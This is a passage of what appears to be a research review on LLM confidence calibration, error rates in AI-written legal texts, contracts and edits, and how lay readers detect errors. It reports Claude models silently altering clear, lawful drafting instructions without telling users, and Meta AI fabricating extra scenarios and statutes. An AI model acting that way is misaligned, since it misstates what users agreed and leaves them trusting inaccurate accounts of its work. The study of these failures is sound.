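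Stated confidence may be less detached from accuracy in larger models. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and found that it forms a confidence estimate as soon as its answer ends, before it is asked for one. When they copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped. Activations at that point explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10%. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time, compared with 75% for token probabilities.

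### Parts of the model that inflate the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to find what raises a model's stated confidence. Two assistants with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an assistant was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers replaced only that answer with the correct one. They kept the cases in which this made confidence fall sharply, and estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the drop. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections reproduced over 70% of the effect. Cutting those connections removed 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high confidence ratings over low ones.

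Steering the ten most important components also improved calibration across whole test sets. On questions about obscure facts, it cut Llama's calibration error from 57 points to 2. But at that setting, Llama's Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.161, compared with 0.146 under weaker steering. Lower is better, so although the stronger steering improved calibration further, it probably made Llama's stated confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In all four comparisons Zhao and colleagues made, a simple formula that maps stated confidence onto observed accuracy gave a lower calibration error than steering did. They present the steering mainly as evidence of causation, and it serves that purpose well.

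In a control experiment to find what these components respond to, Zhao and colleagues replaced a wrong answer with a different, plausible wrong answer. Confidence fell almost as much as when they substituted the true answer. They write that the model is "confident in what it said, not in what is true". This fits the own-answer effect, but all the substitutes here appeared in the assistant's turn, so confidence also depends on whether the answer is the one the model would have given.

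### Does the internal estimate track the truth?

The same doubt applies to the internal accuracy signal. A model's judgement of its own answer usually agrees with the facts, so weights fitted to predict accuracy might be tracking that judgement instead. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by collecting right answers that a model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right. A signal of accuracy should score the right answers higher. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, weights fitted on one subject and tested on another mostly scored them lower. Weights fitted by a standard method, which compares right answers with wrong ones and ignores the model's judgement, still followed that judgement in all eight comparisons. Lu selected conflicts in which the model's judgement was strong, so the result doesn't show how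 common such conflicts are, though they are the cases in which people most need a warning.

Much of the signal may also come from the question rather than the model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether one model would be right from the activations of a different model reading the same question. This worked about as well as using the first model's own activations, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On questions where the models differed, a model's own activations worked about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, trained for the task, predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did.

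Even an estimate of a question's difficulty can predict errors better than the model's stated confidence. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used activations from after the question and before the answer to predict whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly. Their predictions beat the models' stated confidence, including on knowledge tests unlike the trivia questions used to fit them. Such a prediction might warn the tenant that models often get local notice rules wrong, but it would be less likely to catch a false belief about those rules that the model holds firmly.

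### Training a model to state a better number

Developers can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence. One common reward gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.90 points at 95% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%, so the model scores better if it states low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

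The difficulty is that a model learns only from numbers it actually tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten answers per question from three models before this kind of training. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered near the top of the scale too. The paper shows that the training signal for stating a particular value $i$ is

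$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\pi_i$ is how often the model states that value, $u_i$ is the average reward for stating it, and $J$ is the average reward over all the values the model states.

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on some question and always states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. If it states 30% once in a thousand tries, the training signal towards 30% is about 0.0004. If it states 30% a fifth of the time, the signal is about 0.07, or 160 times as strong. A model that starts out nearly always stating 95% therefore gets little training signal towards the lower number, even though the lower number scores better. After reward training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

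The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, spreads out the model's confidence numbers before reward training. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and its own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts are right, the right ones get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. The model then trains on the same number of examples for each target value. It learns confidence from all the attempts but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't pick up bad solutions.

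The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on mathematics. Calibration error is in percentage points, and discrimination is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Error, mathematics | Discrimination, mathematics | Error, other tasks | Discrimination, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 34.4 | 0.72 | 46.9 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 | 0.73 | 51.5 | 0.64 |
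| Reward for right answers and confidence | 14.5 | 0.82 | 31.2 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT first, then the same reward | 8.6 | 0.86 | 18.2 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT greatly improved calibration with all five reward methods the paper tried, and average accuracy rose slightly. This shows that poor confidence figures aren't inherent to language models. But the improvement carried over only partly to other tasks, where an 18-point error remained and discrimination rose only from 0.66 to 0.71. Someone using a model for tenancy law would be in that position if its confidence training had been on mathematics.

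Training on legal drafting itself would need clauses already marked right or wrong. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat calibration as a model's description of its own behaviour, and note that checking this description requires an external source of truth.

### From short answers to a whole document

Nearly all of these experiments used multiple-choice or short-answer questions, and most used small open models. The evidence on leading models is limited, but it suggests that the problem persists. It includes the GPT-5.2 result and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages from their writing. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than chance. Three of the others scored around chance while stating 73% to 88% confidence on average. This is one narrow and unusual task, so the result is weak evidence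 of how often the same thing happens in legal work.

A single confidence figure for a long document is also ambiguous. If a planning statement makes 200 claims, "95% sure" could mean that about 190 of them are right, or that there is a 95% chance of no errors at all. The second standard is much stricter. If each claim were 99% likely to be right and errors were independent, the chance of an error-free document would be only 13%. Errors in real documents often aren't independent, because a drafter who starts from the wrong statute will get many later points wrong.

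Researchers have begun training models to rate their confidence in each claim separately. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model add a confidence score to every statement in a long answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to divide its answer into separately checkable claims, score its confidence in each, and use the scores to decide which claims to keep. Dropping doubtful claims suits encyclopedic answers, where leaving out a birthplace does little harm, but in a lease it could cause omissions like the missing notice period.

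Claim-level scores are not yet reliably better either. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the proposed method had a calibration error of 20.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, while showing the model a few examples gave 4.6. Contracts and planning documents need confidence scores for claims that depend on one another and calibration for specialist, high-stakes fields, both of which the paper lists as future work. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to open-ended writing, where it is less clear what counts as correct.

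## How often are model-written legal texts, contracts and plans wrong?

Published error rates for model-written legal text range from about 1% to nearly 90%. Some of the spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from what researchers count as an error, which may be an invented citation, a false answer, or a clause that a lawyer would have to redraft.

### Legal answers and citations

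The highest error rates come from early chatbots. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked public models about American federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports the hallucination rates from that study as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. Some of the questions were close to memory tests, including a task that gave a model only a case's citation and year and asked for the main holding, the legal point the court decided. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers to that task by hand and could confirm only 42 as correct.

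Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination‐Free?*, tested three commercial legal research tools and found hallucinations in roughly 17% to 33% of their answers, even though the tools search a database of cases and statutes before answering. That range counts false statements broadly, although some later papers describe it as a rate of false citations. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, and such answers can be unhelpful without being false. In one example quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

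These figures are now mostly out of date. According to LLRX, the study predates Lexis's release of Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's release of CoCounsel in August 2025. The newer tools still make mistakes. According to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026), in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. However, one brief isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

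In a larger and more recent test of ordinary chatbots, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each the free default in ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 case citations and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

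Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. Citing lesser-known cases doesn't explain the recent rise in errors, even though Kalai and colleagues' argument about one-off facts would lead us to expect more errors on cases that few documents mention. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rate.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave a substantial chance that a document contains a false one. If a document cites ten cases and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false citation is 12% at GPT-4o's rate and 49% at GPT-5.1's. These are minimum figures because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for something the court never decided.

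*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when no available authority supports the point, a situation that can lead to this subtler error. Models read excerpts from American court opinions with a cited case's holding blanked out and had to choose the right holding from a list of five. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added a "none of these" option to every list. The six text-writing models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of the items where none was right. The most cautious of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had chosen correctly 88% of the time on the original test.

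Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the items with no right answer. But it also chose "none" for 26% of the items that did have one, compared with under 8% for every text-writing model. Most of the text-writing models were cheap, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may do better. On the other hand, a model drafting a brief isn't given a "none of these" option.

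Measured error rates also depend on the records that researchers check against. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) scored the same texts from four systems against two versions of a national legal registry, built ten weeks apart. The measured hallucination rate was 15% to 21% with the first version and 0.1% to 1.1% with the second, and the ranking of the systems changed. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by checking citations in Westlaw as well as in a free database.

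Most of these tests ask precise questions, but a tenant may not know the legal term for her problem. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that vague questions lead to more hallucinations, and that a model is likely to accept a user's mistaken premise and build on it. Both claims are plausible, but the paper presents them as expectations and doesn't measure either.

### Confident verdicts on Indian contract law

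John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, measured both accuracy and stated confidence. In early 2026, they gave 60 contract-law scenarios to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. They based the scenarios on decided cases but removed names, dates and places so that a model couldn't just recognise a famous case. Each chatbot had to give a verdict, the statute that supported it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

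| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 (88%) | 46 (77%) | 41 (68%) |
| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong at confidence 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Same, as a share of all 60 cases | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Same, as a share of wrong answers | 57% | 64% | 100% |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

John and colleagues define the high-confidence error rate as the share of all 60 cases that a model got wrong with high confidence. For someone deciding what to check, the share of wrong answers that were given with high confidence is more informative. Meta AI gave all its mistakes a confidence score of 9 or 10, so a user who checked only the answers scored 8 or below would have caught none of them. With ChatGPT, the same user would have caught three of the seven mistakes. Meta AI also stated higher confidence than Perplexity on average, although it was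 right less often.

Perplexity gave a plausible but false rule for a case in which a property seller breaks the contract. The buyer immediately hires someone else to complete the transaction, without giving the seller written notice, and sues for the extra cost. The claim fails because section 20 of India's amended Specific Relief Act requires a buyer to give the seller at least 30 days' written notice before recovering that cost this way. Perplexity instead referred to a "7-day cure period", which does not exist in the Act.

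A seven-day cure period doesn't look odd, because cure periods are common in contracts and seven days is a reasonable length. Someone who relied on it might send a notice, wait a week and hire a replacement on the eighth day, more than three weeks too early, and could then be unable to recover the money. Checking only the verdict might not expose the mistake. The buyer in the test case gave no notice at all, so the claim would also fail under a seven-day rule, and a chatbot could reach the right result from the wrong law. In their marking scheme for this case, John and colleagues count an invented notice period as an error.

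Ten of the 60 cases depended on a 2018 amendment to the same Act. Under the amendment, courts should normally grant specific performance, an order to carry out a contract, which had previously been left to their discretion. ChatGPT got seven of these cases right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. John and colleagues suggest that the large number of older judgments outweighs the newer statute, much as Mik expects with English law on liquidated damages. The idea is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence for it, because each chatbot got only one more case right in the control group, which covered established law on damages and contract terms. John and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe the cause inside the models.

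John and colleagues told each chatbot to answer as a senior jurist equivalent to a judge of India's Supreme Court and to give a definitive verdict. They acknowledge that this wording may have raised the confidence scores. A definitive verdict is a poor fit for some questions, such as whether the amendment applies to contracts made before it. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that judgment in 2024, so an accurate answer would say that the law is unsettled. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The prompt left little room to answer "unsettled", but Meta AI could still have given a low confidence score.

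After the last case, Meta AI also made up 30 more scenarios and answered them in the required format, with verdicts, high confidence scores and statutory authorities that had no basis in Indian law.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about their use of AI. About 79% said they had come across a fabricated case, and 53% said they only sometimes cross-checked AI output. Most (82%) knew that submitting a fabricated case could put them in contempt of court, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Students who had seen fabricated cases several times rated their own checking at an average of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never seen one.

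John and colleagues suggest that students may start checking citations after a bad experience. It is just as likely that students who already check have more bad experiences because they find more of the fakes. The students were a convenience sample reporting on their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for Indian law students in general. They also didn't judge any answers as part of the survey, so the results can't show whether they would have spotted the seven-day rule.

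### Written judgments and explanations

A full written judgment is harder to grade than a verdict alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, the exam for members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law, after which human candidates get two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. The researchers also built a system that looked up relevant law for the models.

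All three models reached satisfactory scores on the multiple-choice questions but failed the written judgment. The faults Karp and colleagues describe include wrongly cited provisions, hallucinated content and weak reasoning. The models are more than a year old, so their failure is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

Even careful raters can give a high overall mark to a text with many errors. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026), four older models explained 60 articles of Vietnamese law in plain language, twice each. Five law students scored the explanations for accuracy and also marked individual errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest accuracy score, 4.71 out of 5, but the students found 196 errors, 41 of them misinterpretations of legal terms. Grok-1 scored 4.39 but had only 89 errors. Le attributes Claude's higher error count to its attempts at more sophisticated analysis.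 The accuracy score also gave most of its weight to preserving the core rule and covering all the conditions, so an explanation could score well and still get details wrong.

### How often are lawyers wrong?

These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often professionals get the same work wrong. *VLAIR*, a report by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, provides one of the few direct comparisons. Vals AI gave 200 American legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained no incorrect elements. The lawyers averaged 71% accuracy, ChatGPT 80%, and the specialist products 79% to 81%, according to figures from the October 2025 report reproduced by Xira.

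By this standard, the lawyers fell short on nearly three questions in ten, and ChatGPT, a general chatbot, beat them by nine points. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that the lawyers came from a single US firm and that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing. If vendors with poor scores withdrew, the published results would make legal products as a group look better than they are. Withdrawals wouldn't change the scores of the lawyers or ChatGPT, so that comparison still stands.

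Lawyers also make citation errors. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic checker on briefs filed in state supreme courts before language models were in use and found several. They didn't estimate how common such errors were, but they describe outright fabrication as rare in that period. A lawyer and a chatbot with the same overall accuracy may therefore make different mistakes, and a reader used to lawyers' mistakes may not think to check whether a case exists.

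### Contract clauses

There is less evidence on drafting than on legal research. The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, which tested four small, cheap models: GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models wrote 22 kinds of clauses for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. A panel of three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite itself, scored each clause from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness and drafting style.

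A clause's final score was its worst score on any of the nine qualities. A clause that scored 1 on eight qualities and 4 on legal soundness would average 1.3, which looks excellent, but its final score would be 4. This makes sense for contracts, since good grammar doesn't make up for an unenforceable term. The table shows the results for all 8,869 clauses.

| Final score | Meaning | Share of clauses |
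|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready to use | 23.9% |
| 2 | Generally safe | 16.8% |
| 3 | Ambiguous or risky | 36.3% |
| 4 | Problematic or potentially unenforceable | 22.9% |
| 5 | Highly dangerous | under 0.1% |

The best model was GPT-5.4 Nano, with 43% of its clauses ready to use and 13% scoring 4 or 5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the figures were 9% and 28%. Consumer contracts were the riskiest, with 27% of clauses scoring 4, compared with 22% for business contracts and 19% for government ones. The models did better on formal drafting and internal consistency, which a lay reader can see, than on legal compliance and the allocation of risk between the parties.

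Many of the defects came from wording that was too broad. One limitation-of-liability clause read "Provider shall not be liable for any damages under any circumstances." It made no exception for fraud, so a court might refuse to enforce it. Restrictions on reverse engineering left out the exceptions for lawful research or for making products work together.

Other clauses were too vague to settle anything. One was meant to establish which country's law applies, but it stated only that the agreement "shall be governed by applicable law". Another required disputes to be "resolved appropriately between the parties", without specifying a court, arbitrator or procedure.

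Missing provisions were common too. Confidentiality clauses often lacked a survival provision, which keeps a duty in force after the contract ends. Without one, a supplier might argue that it could disclose a customer's secrets the day after the contract expired. Termination clauses lacked survival provisions and cure periods, and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) left out how and when to give notice of a claim.

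These percentages probably overstate how often ordinary requests would go wrong, because the researchers wrote each prompt to target one of 34 known types of failure. They also told the models to return only the clause, which ruled out notes about omissions and questions about which law applied. Small models may do worse than the leading ones.

The scoring is uncertain as well. People reviewed only about 10% of the clauses, and Karp and colleagues found that model graders often disagreed with the official examiners in Poland. No lawyers wrote clauses for comparison, so it isn't clear how many lawyers' drafts would have counted as ready to use.

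Larger models can also err by changing what the user asked for. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 current models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as writing up negotiated payment terms, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. On legal requests, the rates were 70.8% for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the rest.

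Some of these changes may have been legal improvements. If a landlord asked for a right to enter at any time, a model that quietly added a 24-hour notice requirement would produce a better lease. But if two parties have already agreed a term, a draft that changes it misstates their agreement, even if the new term is fairer. AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes. In about three-quarters of those conversations, the model admitted substituting its own judgment, which it had not disclosed when it delivered the draft.

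### Damage from editing

People also give models finished documents to revise, and a model can introduce errors into text that was correct. Measuring this would normally require someone to compare every version by hand, but *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids that by using edits that can be undone. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 professional fields. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then gets those files and an instruction to merge them back in date order. If both edits are perfect, the result matches the original, so any difference is an error the model introduced.

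For each field, a program extracts the contents of both versions and compares their meaning. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. A model could get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, so Laban and colleagues also checked that the models made the edits.

The full test chains ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits. The table shows the percentage of the original that the three best models preserved. It also gives the share of runs with at least one severe failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

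| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |

These three models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 edits, and the average across all 19 models tested was 50%. Severe failures accounted for about 80% of the damage, while many other round trips left the document almost intact. Finding nothing wrong in the first few edits is therefore weak evidence that the later ones are safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the best ones mostly altered it. In a contract, a changed date or sum may be harder to notice than a missing clause.

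The models damaged longer documents more. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000 tokens (roughly 7,500 words). Many commercial contracts are longer than that. Irrelevant files in the same workspace also worsened the results. Giving four OpenAI models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

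Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the experiment as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying their work. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five best models in the original results. Few people would ask for 20 major restructurings of a lease without reading it in between, but someone who can't judge the contents might not notice the damage even after reading it.

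*DocOps* (2026), a test of AI agents on complex document tasks, found that the agents often made edits that looked right locally while losing track of the document as a whole. They also damaged formulas, headings and bookmarks, and often failed to check whether the result met the task's specific requirements.

No one seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 with the models released since March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4 in 16 months, so current models probably lose less than 25%, though how much less is unknown.

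### Plans

There is little evidence on how often model-written plans are wrong. The closest results are for financial models, which are spreadsheets that project a business's income, costs and cash from assumptions. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written financial modeling tasks. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists a best pass rate of 15.8%, or 16 tasks, for OpenAI's Astra in Codex. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came second with 7.9%, or 8 tasks.

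Those rates are low partly because the list includes only benchmarks that leading models have not yet solved. A pass rate also doesn't distinguish a spreadsheet with one wrong formula from a useless one, although that formula can affect every figure that depends on it. The leaderboard doesn't give a pass rate for human analysts.

There don't appear to be any measured error rates for project plans, business plans or planning statements. One difficulty is that a plan mixes several kinds of claim. A model-written plan for a café might state that the rent is £2,000 a month, that this comes to £20,000 a year, and that the café will serve 150 customers a day. A researcher could check the monthly rent against the lease, and arithmetic shows that the yearly figure should be £24,000. Nobody can judge the customer forecast until the café has been open for a while. The plan might also leave out the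 licence the café needs for its outdoor tables, which a researcher would notice only with a list of what such a plan should contain.

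## How well do lay readers notice the errors?

If the tenant had noticed the missing notice period before signing, it would have done her no harm. To find out how often people notice such errors, researchers need documents whose errors they already know, usually because they planted them. They can then measure the detection rate, the share of real errors a reader finds, and count false alarms, the faults a reader reports where there are none. They need both figures because a reader who objected to every clause in a lease would catch every error without telling good clauses from bad. Most research on lay readers measures something easier, such as which advice people prefer or how likely they think an answer is to be right.

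*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, reports that in a survey of more than 900 people, 21% had asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of those found the advice credible and acted on it. In *A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice*, Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) found that people thought models more valuable for tenancy and tax questions than for divorces or civil disputes.

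### Which advice do people prefer?

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments with 288 people in the UK. The researchers prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real posts from a legal advice forum, and got one answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and one from a British lawyer. In the first two experiments, each person read one answer to every question, nine by the model and nine by lawyers. After each answer, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on it.

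| | Readers | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the answers had no labels, people were slightly more willing to act on the model's advice, and the second experiment confirmed this with new readers. With labels, the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that labels reduce the preference is weak, with a Bayes factor of about 1.6, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. But the labels don't seem to have put people off the model, since advice labelled as the model's got the highest average rating in the table.

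In the third experiment, another 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. Their discrimination was 0.59, which means that if they compared a random lawyer's answer with a random model's answer, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers in the first two experiments may have partly sensed which answers came from the model, and preferred them anyway.

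These experiments measured readers' preferences and their ability to recognise the source, not whether they noticed errors. Someone could recognise a model's prose every time without knowing whether the law in it was right. Schneiders and colleagues also did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the readers' preference may have been justified.

A few of the published examples suggest otherwise. In one, a homeowner's council had rejected a metal fence and insisted on basic timber. The model's answer was to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence needs no planning permission if it meets national rules, which limit its height but not its material or colour. Stricter limits can apply to listed buildings and in conservation areas and national parks. A homeowner who read only the model's answer might give up a fence that the law allows. Another question gave the wrong name for the statute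 on a traffic ticket. The model's answer repeated the wrong name and described an offence under it, whereas the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to. Nobody in the experiments saw both answers to the same question, so readers could not spot errors by comparing them.

### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring whether people notice errors, using questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The 301 American participants, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects, each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

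The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which the participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, this confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The table shows how well the estimates and the model's confidence each separated right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were in the model's ordinary style.

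| Model | Questions | Discrimination, model's internal confidence | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only a little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Each model's internal confidence separated them much better, but its explanations didn't convey that confidence to readers. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' estimates of the models' accuracy were further from the actual accuracy than the models' internal confidence was. Readers mostly trusted the answers too much.

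The size of that overestimate depends on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to chatbots doing better would naturally guess too high, but that doesn't explain why they were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

The multiple-choice participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the same option as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they did slightly worse than the model, answering 33% of those questions correctly compared with the model's 39%.

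### Longer explanations and honest hedges

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence expressed in the model's answers ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and whether they came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Each participant saw a mixture of these styles.

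Readers trusted an answer more when its wording was more certain, as one would hope. They also trusted it more with a short explanation than with none, and most with a long one, but the extra text didn't help them find the wrong answers. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

In these experiments, the wording was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so "sure" could accompany an answer to which the model had given a low probability. To estimate the effect of wording that matched the model's internal confidence, the researchers set two cut-offs. The right wording was "not sure" below the lower cut-off and "sure" above the higher one. They then kept only the ratings in which the participant had happened to see the right wording, roughly a third of the total because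 there were three levels of certainty.

In the matched ratings, both gaps were smaller than with the models' ordinary explanations. This suggests that lay readers can use a warning if the model gives one at the right time. However, no participant used a system whose hedges were consistently honest. Over time, people might learn to rely on such hedges more, or might stop noticing them.

Judging the model's answers better also didn't help participants give better answers themselves. Matched wording helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to correct it. A clause marked "not sure" might prompt the tenant to look up the law or ask a housing adviser, which the participants couldn't do. But neither hedges nor confidence scores can flag an omission the model hasn't detected.

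### What people do with planted errors

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 77 participants recruited from two universities did while working with a chatbot that gave them false information. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4, to make particular mistakes and defend them if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each task and could also use a search engine.

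| Task | False information | How a participant could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | Common sense |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 errors, such as wrong prices and places in other cities | An online search |

The researchers measured overreliance by how much of the false information ended up in each person's work. For the ranking task, they compared each person's score when using the chatbot with their score without it. They also logged mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. They divided the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar windows. Five patterns of behaviour were associated with high or low overreliance.

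In the travel task, people who overrelied heavily pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unchanged. Those who overrelied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the summary task, those who overrelied heavily jumped between prominent parts of the page and pasted long blocks, while others moved to particular words and corrected them.

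Reading the task before turning to the chatbot was a sign of lower overreliance. In the summary and travel tasks, some participants began by scrolling slowly through the instructions or the article, which never appeared among the groups with high overreliance. In the ranking task, people with low overreliance tended to read the chatbot's reply once and then rank the items themselves, while those with high overreliance went back to the reply for nearly every item.

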